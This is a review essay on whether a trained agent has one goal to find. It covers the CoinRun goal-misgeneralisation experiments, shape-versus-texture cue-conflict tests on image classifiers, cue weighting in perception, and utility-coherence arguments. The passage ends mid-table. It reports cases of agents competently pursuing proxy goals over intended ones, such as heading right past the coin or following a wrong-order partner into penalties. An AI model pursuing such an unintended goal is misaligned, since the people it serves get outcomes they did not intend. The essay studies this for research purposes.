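# Does an agent have a single goal to find? Whether the question is well posed

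## What it means to test which goal an agent pursues

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, a scoring rule rewards some outcomes, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to earn more reward. What the program ends up pursuing may differ from what the scoring rule rewarded. Researchers commonly check this by taking two outcomes that always occurred together in training, building a situation where they occur separately, and seeing which one the program heads for. The method assumes that the program has a goal to find, and usually that it has just one.

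An agent is a system that takes a sequence of actions in an environment, where each action affects what it encounters next. Its policy is the rule, here usually a trained neural network, that maps what it observes to what it does. The reward function is the rule that scores outcomes during training. A goal is an outcome, or a feature of outcomes, that the agent's actions tend to bring about even when circumstances change. The trained agent's goal, if it has one, need not match the reward function used to train it.

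### The CoinRun experiment

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. Reaching it earned a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ended the episode. The researchers then moved the coin to a random reachable spot. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the right-hand end of the level.

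The observation covers only what happened in a sample of levels. The natural description, that the agent wanted to go right, adds a prediction about levels nobody has run. It also adds the explanation that the agent makes these moves because they lead right and would make other moves if those led right instead. And it hints that the coin doesn't matter to the agent.

Langosco and colleagues checked part of the prediction. Because the coin had always been beside a wall, the agent might have learned to go to the wall, and ordinary levels do not distinguish that goal from "go right". So they made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right, which favours "go right". The network has two outputs, an actor that picks the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward lies ahead and guides the actor's training. In a typical run,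 however, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just left of the wall, so someone inferring the goal from the critic would have concluded that it was to reach the wall.

It is harder to say whether the coin has any effect on the agent. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and ran their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. But the coin often lies on the way, and a crude program that only cycled through three rightward moves collected it in 55.50% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues think the 3.63-point difference plausibly reflects the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and they show a level in which it jumps against the right-hand wall forever with the coin in plain view behind it. Langosco and colleagues found slightly more evidence that the coin matters, since their agent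 missed it less often than a policy blind to coins would have. The two groups used different baselines, so neither result can be used to correct the other. Together they support the claim that the agent mostly goes right wherever the coin is, but they do not establish that the coin has no effect on it.

### Goal misgeneralisation

What happened in CoinRun is called goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent acts competently in a new environment but towards something other than the intended goal. This competence distinguishes it from ordinary failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) show both kinds of failure in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the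 spheres in the wrong order, it skilfully followed that partner around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another.

The two groups define the phenomenon differently, and the difference matters for what a test can find. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's recorded behaviour. They calculate how probable the record would be if the agent were pursuing some reward function, averaging over a range of candidate reward functions:

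P(record | agent) = Σ P(record | reward function R) × prior weight of R

They then compute the same sum over "devices", fixed rules that map observations to actions with no reward function behind them. If the agent sum is larger on average and the agent earns little reward in the new environment, they count the case as goal misgeneralisation. The calculation worked as expected on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid, giving a 0.9999 probability of an agent for a path that led to the goal's old location and 0.0674 for one that wandered at random unless it came across a memorised route. The sums become intractable in large environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that Langosco and colleagues formalise goal-directedness but not what counts as low reward.

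Shah and colleagues use a less demanding definition, in which behaviour in a setting is consistent with a goal if the system performs the corresponding task well in that setting. The system need not represent the goal internally or desire it. They also require that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting, so that incompetence cannot explain its failure. Several goals can be consistent with the same behaviour, so by this definition the question "which goal does it have?" can have several correct answers.

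### Why training data cannot choose

In the CoinRun training levels, an agent that goes for the coin and an agent that goes for the right-hand end make equally good moves and earn the same reward, so no amount of training on these levels can distinguish them. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) formalize this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* with the "training-compatible goal set". A reward function belongs to the set if, in every state the agent visited in training, the trained agent's action has the highest expected reward under that function. CoinRun's set includes functions that reward reaching the coin and functions that reward reaching the end of the level. It also includes many others, because shuffling the values of states that never came up in training doesn't change any reward the agent received in training.

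Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if, under every training distribution, both goals make exactly the same policies optimal. If the two goals diverge badly in some situation outside training, and the training method may output any agent that is fully capable by the training objective, then it may output one that pursues the wrong goal in that situation. The lemma does not establish how likely this is. In practice, the likelihood depends on which solutions are easiest for the network and training algorithm to reach. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies (stand-in goals that correlate with the intended one in training) to be learned instead of the intended goal when they rest on simpler features or yield reward more often.

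Training can select between two goals if some levels distinguish them, but a very small share of such levels may not be enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal does badly on the intended goal, and non-distinguishing if every such policy is also optimal for the intended goal. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in three small grid games. With standard training, agents in two of the games kept pursuing the proxy until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the third, about 1% was enough. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization.

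If the goals an agent might be pursuing called for the same actions throughout training, the training record doesn't show which one it pursues, and a tester has to create that evidence. A decorrelation test does this by putting the trained agent in an environment where those goals call for different actions.

### The likeness to cue-conflict tests

The method resembles cue-conflict tests on image classifiers, in which researchers show a network a picture whose shape suggests one label and whose texture suggests another. In both settings, the system has learned from cases where two cues agreed, and the tester makes them disagree. One experiment by Langosco and colleagues closely follows this design. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time over 102 trials, leaving out cases where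 the red line blocked the way, so it followed colour over shape.

But a classifier gives one label per image, whereas an agent acts many times in an episode and may serve both goals in turn. It could run to the right-hand wall and then come back for the coin. Langosco and colleagues saw something similar in a game where the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. When there were more keys than it needed, their agent went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a language-model agent always fetched the key it needed and reached its goal, but a useless key also changed its path. A score based only on where the agent ended up would not show that effect.

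### When the question is well posed

Mathematicians call a problem well posed if a solution exists, if there is only one, and if it changes only slightly when the data change slightly. Jacques Hadamard introduced these criteria in 1902. Problems that involve inferring causes from effects often don't meet them. For example, a tiny error in today's temperature readings can produce a very different estimate of yesterday's temperatures. Inferring a goal from behaviour also means inferring a cause from its effects, so there is reason to ask about each condition separately.

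**Does the agent have a goal?** A test that chooses between two goals will pick one even if the agent has no goal. It would classify the crude CoinRun program that cycled through rightward moves as pursuing the right-hand end, although its designers gave it only a list of moves. Krakovna and Kramar explicitly list "the agent learns a goal" among their simplifying assumptions, along with the assumption that training picks the goal at random from the compatible set.

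**Does the agent have only one goal?** Uniqueness can fail harmlessly, since doubling every reward leaves behaviour unchanged and nobody would count the result as a second goal. The failure is real when an agent has two distinct goals. Armstrong and colleagues, who were demonstrating their company's proprietary training method, built a "prudent" agent that maximises the average of two reward functions, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. It collected the coin in 65.42% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent and 71.70% for an agent directed at the coin alone. The question of which goal the prudent agent pursues has no correct answer, because its makers gave it both.

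Mixtures can also arise without anyone designing them. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in short episodes to gather apples while monsters chased it, with shields available for protection. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and it no longer needed them. It did not collect them at every opportunity, and Shah and colleagues place its goal partway along a spectrum from "shields only when there are monsters" to "shields always".

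A finding about an agent's goal should be stable across tests. If an agent prefers colour to shape with gems and lines, it should also do so with rings and crosses. Otherwise, the finding applies only to gems and lines. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 100 maze agents to reach coloured shapes and tested each on all 276 possible pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. Shape tended to guide their agents more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues had found. The two studies used different agents, mazes and objects, so this does not show that any single agent changed its preference. It does mean that a test with one pair of objects is weak evidence of what maze agents in general pursue.

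Researchers disagree about how often the three conditions hold, because they disagree about what a trained agent has inside it or what it takes to have a goal. Some think a sufficiently capable agent has a single goal. The usual argument, as AI Impacts reconstructs it, is that whatever an agent cares about, it does best by assigning consistent values to outcomes and maximising the expected value. Others follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance and treat an agent's goal as whichever goal best predicts its behaviour, so the CoinRun agent's goal is "go right" to the extent that this predicts its behaviour better than "reach the wall" and "get the coin" do. According to shard theory, training leaves an agent with several motivations that different contexts trigger, in which case the coin and the right-hand end might both attract the agent, with the balance shifting from level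 to level. Or the agent may have no goal, only heuristics, which are learned rules such as "move right, and jump at a gap". These would carry it past the coin without its weighing the value of any outcome.

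## Forced-choice tests in image classifiers: shape against texture

Image classifiers are simpler than agents, yet researchers have disagreed for years about whether the standard ones recognise objects by shape or by texture. Some of the disagreement is about the networks, but much of it comes from how people build and score the tests.

### The cat with elephant skin

The best-known experiment is in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018). It tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which analyse a picture by passing small filters across it. The networks were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. To put shape and texture in conflict, the researchers used style transfer, which keeps the contours of one picture but gives it the surface patterns of another. One hybrid had the outline of a cat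 and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a standard network, gave it a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant, and its next two guesses were a lemur and a black swan.

The shapes came from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as bear, bottle and truck. The textures came from 48 pictures, three per category. Many man-made objects have no distinctive surface, so the "texture" of a bottle was many bottles side by side. Geirhos and colleagues kept only source pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. They then made 1,280 hybrids, five for every combination of a shape category and a texture category, and excluded the 80 with matching categories from the analysis.

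Ten people saw the same hybrids for a fifth of a second each and then clicked one of 16 icons. Their instructions favoured neither cue and told them there was no right or wrong answer. Geirhos and colleagues scored people and networks in the same way:

shape bias = S / (S + T)

Here S is the number of hybrids that received the label of their shape, and T is the number that received the label of their texture. Hybrids that received any other label don't count. People scored 95.9%. ResNet-50 scored 22.1%, and the other three networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%.

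The researchers also repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped predict the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures scored 81% for shape. The architecture was the same, so the preference for texture depended heavily on the training data.

### What the score leaves out

The score is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how often a network gives either the shape or the texture label. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary networks. One gives the shape label for 8% of hybrids and the texture label for 2%, while the other gives them for 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%, although the first network gives neither label for 90% of hybrids.

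Real networks miss both cues often enough for this to matter. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, reported the two rates separately. Their ResNet-50 gave the shape label for 11.7% of the hybrids and the texture label for 48.4%, so for about 40% it gave neither. When they trained with Sobel filtering, which reduces some of the training pictures to their edges, the shape bias rose from 19.5% to 24.8%. Most of that rise came from a drop of 9.5 percentage points in texture answers, while shape answers rose by only 1.1 points.

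The choice of labels affects the result too. A network trained on ImageNet chooses among 1,000 labels, but the test considers only a few. If a network's first guess is rabbit and its second is cat, but only cat is on the test's list, the test records "cat". Kim and colleagues averaged over a range of ImageNet-trained CNNs and found that, with the shortened list, the networks gave the shape label for 20% of hybrids and the texture label for 30%. With the full label set, they gave the shape label for 4% and the texture label for 21%, so their first choice matched neither cue for three-quarters of the hybrids. Calculated from these averages, shape's share of the answers that matched either cue falls from 40% with the shortened list to 16% with the full set. The shortened list therefore understated the networks' preference for texture and overstated how well they recognised either cue.

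People's shape score of 95.9% may partly reflect how hard it is to recognise the textures in the hybrids. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture of hybrids from the original set. The participants got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues had themselves remarked that many of the pictures seemed hard to recognise. A person who recognises only the shape will give it as the answer whatever they prefer, so if this happens often, the score isn't a pure measure of preference.

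Kim and colleagues propose replacing the ratio with two separate measures. They show a network pictures that contain only contours, or only patches of texture, and record how high it ranks the correct label among all its labels. Each picture scores 1 divided by that rank, so second place scores 1/2, and the average score is the network's sensitivity to that cue. They applied this to ResNets whose numbers they had stored with fewer and fewer bits, which gradually degrades a network. Sensitivity to both shape and texture fell, yet the same networks appeared to move towards shape on the original hybrids. A reader who had only the ratio could have concluded that the degraded networks were becoming more like people.

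Even if the answers are counted perfectly, the result depends on how strong each cue is in the pictures. Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole image, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, faded the background of the original hybrids to white in steps. As the background texture disappeared, the shape bias of every network they tested rose steadily. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that ResNet-50's preference for texture grew linearly with the strength of the background texture.

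The test procedure also affects the result. With the background left unchanged, Tartaglini and colleagues measured a shape bias of 2% for ResNet-50, compared with about 20% in the original experiment, because they used a procedure based on triplets of images instead of asking for a label. The 22.1% figure for ResNet-50 therefore depends on both the pictures and the procedure, and changing either can change it considerably, though this doesn't make the preference for texture an illusion.

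### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection to the test. They distinguish the cue a network prefers when two cues conflict from the cue it relies on to classify ordinary pictures. A network might follow texture in a hybrid because texture is more conspicuous there, but depend mainly on shape in normal use. To measure reliance, they remove one cue from ordinary photographs and see how much accuracy the network loses.

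Burgert and colleagues used 800 photographs, 50 for each of 16 categories. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths fine surface detail but keeps edges. They suppressed global shape, meaning the overall outline, by cutting each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shape, the contours of parts such as an ear or a wheel. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written category names because the researchers suspected that the icons in the original experiment had nudged people towards shape. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each system kept. CLIP is a model trained to match images with text.

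| | Without texture | Without global shape | Without local shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP | 95% | 96% | 76% |
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |

The 28% accuracy on shuffled pictures is hard to reconcile with the idea that ResNet-50 recognises objects by texture alone. Shuffling the pieces leaves the surface patterns within each piece intact, so a network that needed only those patterns should have done well. The 80% accuracy on smoothed pictures is weaker evidence, because ResNet-50 could use texture whenever it is present and contours only when it isn't. If either cue is enough to identify the object, removing one reduces accuracy only slightly, even if the network normally uses it.

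Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their filters weaken a cue but don't eliminate it, and that shuffling adds block edges that may confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape. Some modern training methods also alter pictures in ways that resemble the shuffling, which may explain part of the gap between the two versions of ResNet-50. Reliance also varied with the type of image, with networks trained on satellite and aerial images depending more on texture and many of those trained on medical images depending more on colour.

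In *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Kayyam (2026) ran both kinds of test on the same networks and found a texture bias with each. The images were artificial and measured 28 by 28 pixels. In training, squares always had stripes and circles always had dots, so either cue was enough to solve the task. The texture stayed inside the object, so the objection about backgrounds doesn't apply. When Kayyam swapped the patterns, accuracy collapsed because the networks followed the texture. The networks also did better with texture alone than with shape alone.

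Kayyam explains the dispute by distinguishing sensitivity to shape from a preference for shape over texture when the two conflict. A network can lose most of its accuracy when contours are scrambled and still classify a hybrid image by its texture. In the abstract of *Position*, Kayyam adds that apparent evidence of shape bias usually reflects a response to local fragments of contour, not to how the parts of an object fit together. This fits the results of Burgert and colleagues quite well, since their ResNet-50's performance fell far more with the loss of local shape than with the loss of global shape.

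Kayyam also claims that the preference is built into the architecture of CNNs, which is harder to accept. Texture alone beat shape alone in every network compared, including one with no convolutions, so the experiment doesn't single out convolution as the cause. Hermann and colleagues raised the shape bias of a ResNet-50 from 19.5% to 62.2% by distorting colours, adding blur and noise, cropping the training pictures less severely and training for longer. They also trained networks on large letters made up of small copies of another letter, and the networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. Kayyam replies that such training changes behaviour but not the underlying mechanism, and that the old preference returns when the pictures change. Whether that is right depends partly on whether "bias" means what a network does or what its design makes easy to learn.

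For the claim that a network has one preferred cue, the agreement between these studies matters more than their disagreement. A single ResNet-50 can follow texture in most of the hybrids where it follows either cue, lose most of its accuracy when local contours are removed, and contain more information about shape than its labels reveal, which Hermann and colleagues found by decoding shape from the network's internal activity. The question "Which cue does it use?" could be about any of these three properties.

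### When the prompt changes the preference

Newer systems called vision-language models join an image network to a language model. Users can ask them about a picture in words, so a tester can ask for one cue or the other. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave the original hybrids to several of these models, all from 2023 and early 2024, and asked which of the 16 categories best described each picture. Most models leaned towards shape, with scores between 52.9% and 73.8%.

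The researchers then varied the prompt, asking for the shape in the picture or for the texture. They also had a language model search for wordings that would raise or lower the score. The shape bias of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, ranged from 49% to 72% across prompts, with little change in how often it named one of the two cues. Hermann and colleagues call a network shape-biased above 50% and texture-biased below it, so by their rule a change of wording alone would move this model from one class to the other. The search used the same hybrids as the final measurement, so the range shows that such prompts exist but not how much an ordinary change of wording would matter. No prompt made the model follow texture consistently.

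Gavrikov and colleagues found that three of the vision-language models put nearly all the probability on one label for any single picture. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the top two labels were the shape and the texture in only 17.7% of cases. But the image network inside these models passes on information about both cues, and most of the selection between them happens in the language model, so high confidence in one label is poor evidence that only one cue was available.

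People's preference for shape can also be changed, but only partly. When Geirhos and colleagues told a separate group to ignore the shapes and click on the texture category, shape bias fell from about 96% to about 70%. The researchers took this to mean that people find shape extremely hard to ignore. According to a later finding, people can name the texture in only 42% of hybrids, so another reason may be that participants had no texture answer to give on many trials.

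### How perception researchers use conflict

Psychologists who study the senses also build objects whose cues disagree, but they do it to find out how much each cue counts. Suppose a person judges the height of a small ridge by looking at it and touching it at the same time. Sight and touch each supply an estimate with some random error. If both are right on average and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the most precise judgement is a weighted sum, as *Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs* sets out:

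combined estimate = w(sight) × estimate(sight) + w(touch) × estimate(touch)

w(sight) = (1/σ²(sight)) / (1/σ²(sight) + 1/σ²(touch))

Here σ² is the variance of an estimate, which measures how much the estimate varies from one occasion to the next. The two weights add up to 1. If touch has four times the variance of sight, sight gets a weight of 0.8 and touch gets 0.2.

An experimenter can measure these weights by making sight and touch disagree. For example, lenses or a computer display might make the ridge look 53 millimetres high while it feels 57 millimetres high. The person then compares it with ordinary ridges until one seems equally high. If that ridge is 53.8 millimetres high, the match is four-fifths of the way from the felt height to the seen height, so sight has a weight of 0.8. Adding visual noise should shift the match towards 57 millimetres, and in experiments of this kind it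 does. The researchers keep the disagreement small because the brain may ignore one of the senses if it is large. A cat's outline filled with elephant skin is a very large disagreement by this standard.

A conflict between cues can also test whether a single cue determines the response. Allen and Goldreich (2026), in *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception*, studied how people judge the size of a disk held between finger and thumb without seeing it. One cue is the distance between the fingers, and two more come from the curve of the edge pressing into the skin of each finger. People might use only the most reliable cue, take a plain average, or weight each cue by its reliability. Allen and Goldreich calculated what each strategy would predict for each person.

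The strategies were hard to tell apart with ordinary round disks. Allen and Goldreich classed eight of 12 people in their first experiment and eight of 11 in their second as weighting the cues by reliability, but with an average confidence of only 0.56 and 0.61. For the third experiment, they printed oval pieces on which the cues disagreed. One was as wide as a disk with a radius of 7 millimetres but had the gentler curve of a disk with a radius of 13 millimetres. They classed ten of 11 people in this experiment as weighting the cues, with an average confidence of 0.98. The method could also detect people who used only their best cue. In simulations with conflicting cues, it correctly identified 843 of 1,000 artificial participants who did so, compared with 445 without the conflict.

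These volunteers also made forced choices, picking the larger of two disks on every trial. So researchers can use conflicting cues and forced choices without assuming that one cue wins. They introduce that assumption in the scoring, when they reduce all the answers to the percentage that went to shape and call the network shape-biased if it is above 50% or texture-biased if it is below.

A person judging a disk's size can give an answer between two cues, but a classifier has no label halfway between cat and elephant, so a single hybrid image can't reveal how much weight it gives each cue. A researcher can instead strengthen or fade one cue in steps, as Tartaglini and colleagues did with the background, and plot how often the network gives the shape label, the texture label or something else. If the network follows texture alone, fading the texture should produce more wrong answers but no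 more shape answers. If it weighs both cues, its label should switch at some point, and that point should move when the researcher makes the shape clearer or fainter. A researcher could run the same test on an agent choosing between two objects by varying how far away each one is.

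## The view that a capable agent has one goal

An agent that sometimes goes for the coin and sometimes for the right-hand end of the level might still have a single goal, if it assigns a value to each and does whatever gains it the most value. Many people who work on AI safety expect capable agents to act like this. They expect one utility function, an assignment of numbers to outcomes, to account for all of such an agent's choices, even if it wants several kinds of things. They argue that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will waste things it values, and that a capable agent would avoid this waste.

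### The utility theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences a utility function can represent. Their theorem is about lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. It has four conditions, or axioms, which Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out in roughly these terms:

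- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, when the rest of the probability goes to the same third lottery in both cases.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it will give up Y for a good enough chance of X with some risk of Z, but not if the risk of Z is too high.

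An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

expected utility = Σ probability of outcome × u(outcome)

Suppose an agent prefers a gem to a coin and a coin to nothing. Let the gem have a utility of 1 and getting nothing a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between a coin for certain and a 60% chance of a gem, the coin has a utility of 0.6. The agent must then prefer a 70% chance of a gem to the coin, and the coin to a 50% chance of a gem. The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary, but once they are chosen, the agent's preferences over lotteries determine every other utility. So if an agent satisfied the axioms, its goal would be unique in the sense that a well-posed question requires. But the theorem gives no reason to think that any agent satisfies them.

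### Money pumps

The usual reason is that violating the axioms leaves an agent worse off. Take an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a penny for any swap it likes. It starts with C and ten pennies. It pays a penny to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. It has C again, but only seven pennies. After two more rounds it has C and one penny. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) gives a similar example with pizza toppings and calls such behaviour a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy does strictly better. Here the agent could have kept C and all ten pennies.

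This simple pump works on an agent that looks no further than the next swap. Suppose the agent knows the whole sequence of offers and that the offers end when it refuses one. It can foresee that if it trades B for A, it will then trade A for C. It prefers B to C, so it pays one penny for B and refuses to trade it for A. A pump needs a more careful design to exploit agents with foresight. In 2022, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book with money-pump arguments for all four axioms.

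Yudkowsky also describes a pump for people who violate independence. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If $0 has a utility of 0, the first preference requires u($1 million) to be greater than 0.9 × u($5 million) and the second requires it to be smaller, so no utility function can fit both preferences.

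To exploit this, an experimenter offers the person a coin toss. Heads pays nothing, and tails gives one of the first pair of gambles. A switch determines which one, and it starts on the certain million. Before the toss, the person has a 50% chance of $1 million and pays a penny to flip the switch, which gives a 45% chance of $5 million instead. After the coin lands tails, the person prefers the certain million and pays another penny to flip the switch back. The person has now spent two pennies to get the same result as leaving the switch alone.

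The person could escape this pump without calculating expected utility by deciding on a plan before the toss and sticking to it, leaving the switch where the first penny put it. Decision theorists call this resolute choice. According to *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013), an agent that chooses this way can depart from expected utility and still avoid dominated strategies, although it may be psychologically hard to keep to a plan one no longer likes. That difficulty may be smaller for a machine.

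### From avoiding waste to one utility function

In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) applied this reasoning to AI, arguing that systems able to improve themselves will converge on a design that comes from von Neumann's work on economics. An agent that discovers it is spending resources only to end up where it started has a reason to change, and its designers have a reason to change it. Training that scores results also favors such changes, since an agent that wastes its moves tends to score lower.

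Yudkowsky concedes that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. But if a system is much more capable than people, they are unlikely to spot waste that it has missed, so it will look to them as if it has consistent preferences.

The words "as if" limit what this argument establishes. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who uses a fixed budget to save as many lives as possible. Apart from complications with very large items, his decisions will look as if he put a consistent price on a life. Suppose he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life, rejects every option above $600,000, and is never offered one in between. His choices fit any price between those two figures, and he may never have thought of a price at all. Similarly, a range of utility functions will fit the choices a tester observes, and the fit doesn't show that any of those functions exists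 inside the agent.

### Many wants in one function

An agent can want several things and still have one utility function, provided that it trades them off consistently. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, three apples worse off than when she started. Had she valued an orange at two apples throughout, she would have refused the first trade. Her utility function would have been:

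u = number of apples + 2 × number of oranges

Any fixed set of exchange rates gives a function of this kind. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes one way a person might combine two competing utility functions, which is to take t times one plus (1 − t) times the other, for some t between 0 and 1. The "prudent" CoinRun agent of Armstrong and colleagues, which maximises the average of two reward functions, is the case where t is one half. On the one-goal view, this agent has a single goal, which is to maximise that average. A test that offers only "coin" and "right-hand end" as answers fails because it leaves out the correct one.

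Wants that change with the situation can go into one function too, if the function takes the situation as an input. Imagine an agent that picks up shields rather than apples when monsters are near, and apples rather than shields when they aren't. These utilities describe it:

| | Shield | Apple |
|---|---|---|
| Monsters near | 2 | 1 |
| No monsters | 0 | 1 |

If the agent paid to swap an apple for a shield when monsters appeared and paid to swap back when they left, it would get what it valued each time, like a person who buys an umbrella in the rain and sells it when the sun comes out. An observer who ignored the monsters would think that the agent kept reversing its preferences, and might even think that someone was exploiting it for money. Under shard theory, the same agent would have two motivations. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour here, so we can't tell which is right from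 the agent's choices alone.

### The objection that any behaviour fits

Once a utility function can depend on the situation, it is hard to say where to stop. Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, showed that if it can depend on the agent's whole history and on its actions, every possible agent maximises some utility function. Take any policy and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

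The policy earns 1 at every step and no other policy earns as much. By this construction, the crude CoinRun program that cycled through three rightward moves is a perfect utility maximiser, and so is a robot that only twitches. The agent that paid three pennies to get C back is one too, since its utility function may give the highest value to exactly that series of trades. AI Impacts, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, compares this to a traveller who pays an airline to fly out and back. The traveller ends up at home with less money but doesn't mind, having wanted the trip itself.

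Shah was arguing against the inference from "this agent is intelligent" to "this agent pursues goals". He left open that people might build goal-directed agents for other reasons. But the construction also makes it harder to find an agent's goal. It gives every agent a utility function, so finding one does not distinguish an agent with a goal from a list of moves. It also means that an agent's utility function is not unique. For example, the standard CoinRun agent maximises a function that rewards each of its actual moves, and its choices may also fit "go right".

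One reply is to restrict what the utility function can depend on. *A simple toy coherence theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) considers an agent in a world without chance and allows it to value only the final state of the world. For example, an agent might be able to move from any room in a house to any other at each step, but always stay where it is. In the kitchen it could have gone to the hall and didn't, so ending in the kitchen must be at least as good as ending in the hall. The same reasoning applies in reverse when it stays in the hall, so the two rooms must have equal value, as must every other pair. Only equal values for all the rooms fit its behaviour, and any behaviour would maximise those.

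With this restriction, an agent can fail. Wentworth and Lorell prove that an agent fails exactly when its inconsistent choices link all the final states together, as the stay-at-home agent's do. They say that Shah's conclusion would hold again if the agent could also value what happens on the way, so their result depends on already having reason to think that the agent cares about final outcomes. They also say that the proof doesn't hold if the agent is uncertain which state it is in, as most real agents are.

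Another reply is to require the utility function to be simple and to predict choices that were not used to construct it. Shah's function fails because writing it down takes complete knowledge of what the agent does. "Go right" is two words long, and it passed at least one test of prediction when Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable and the agent carried on through it. Fernandez takes a similar line in *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, accepting Shah's argument as technically sound but asking when it is a good idea to model something as a utility maximiser. It isn't a good idea for the twitching robot, because a function that rewards each twitch is no shorter than a list of the twitches.

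The simplicity requirement is vague until someone specifies how simple the function must be. A short function that fits most of an agent's choices may be a reasonable alternative to a longer one that fits them all.

Both replies turn the one-goal view into a claim that researchers have to check for each agent. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tried to do this for language models by fitting utility functions to their choices. Money pumps can't provide this check because they don't reveal which outcomes the agent cares about. AI Impacts defends the weaker conclusion that pressure to be consistent moves agents towards goal-directed behaviour but doesn't guarantee it.

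### Committees and incomplete preferences

Another objection is that although capable agents avoid sure losses, this doesn't give them a single utility function. It concerns completeness, which in 1962 the game theorist Robert Aumann called "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms (quoted in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, 2023).

An agent that doesn't prefer either of two things may be indifferent between them, or it may have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Adding a small bonus to one option distinguishes the two cases. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gets an eleventh. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. If an agent goes for the coin half the time and the gem half the time, a tester could move the coin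 one step closer. An indifferent agent should then go for the coin.

Committees can have such gaps even when every member has a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, imagine that they share a pizza and that either of them can veto a change of topping. These are three of the toppings and their utilities:

| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
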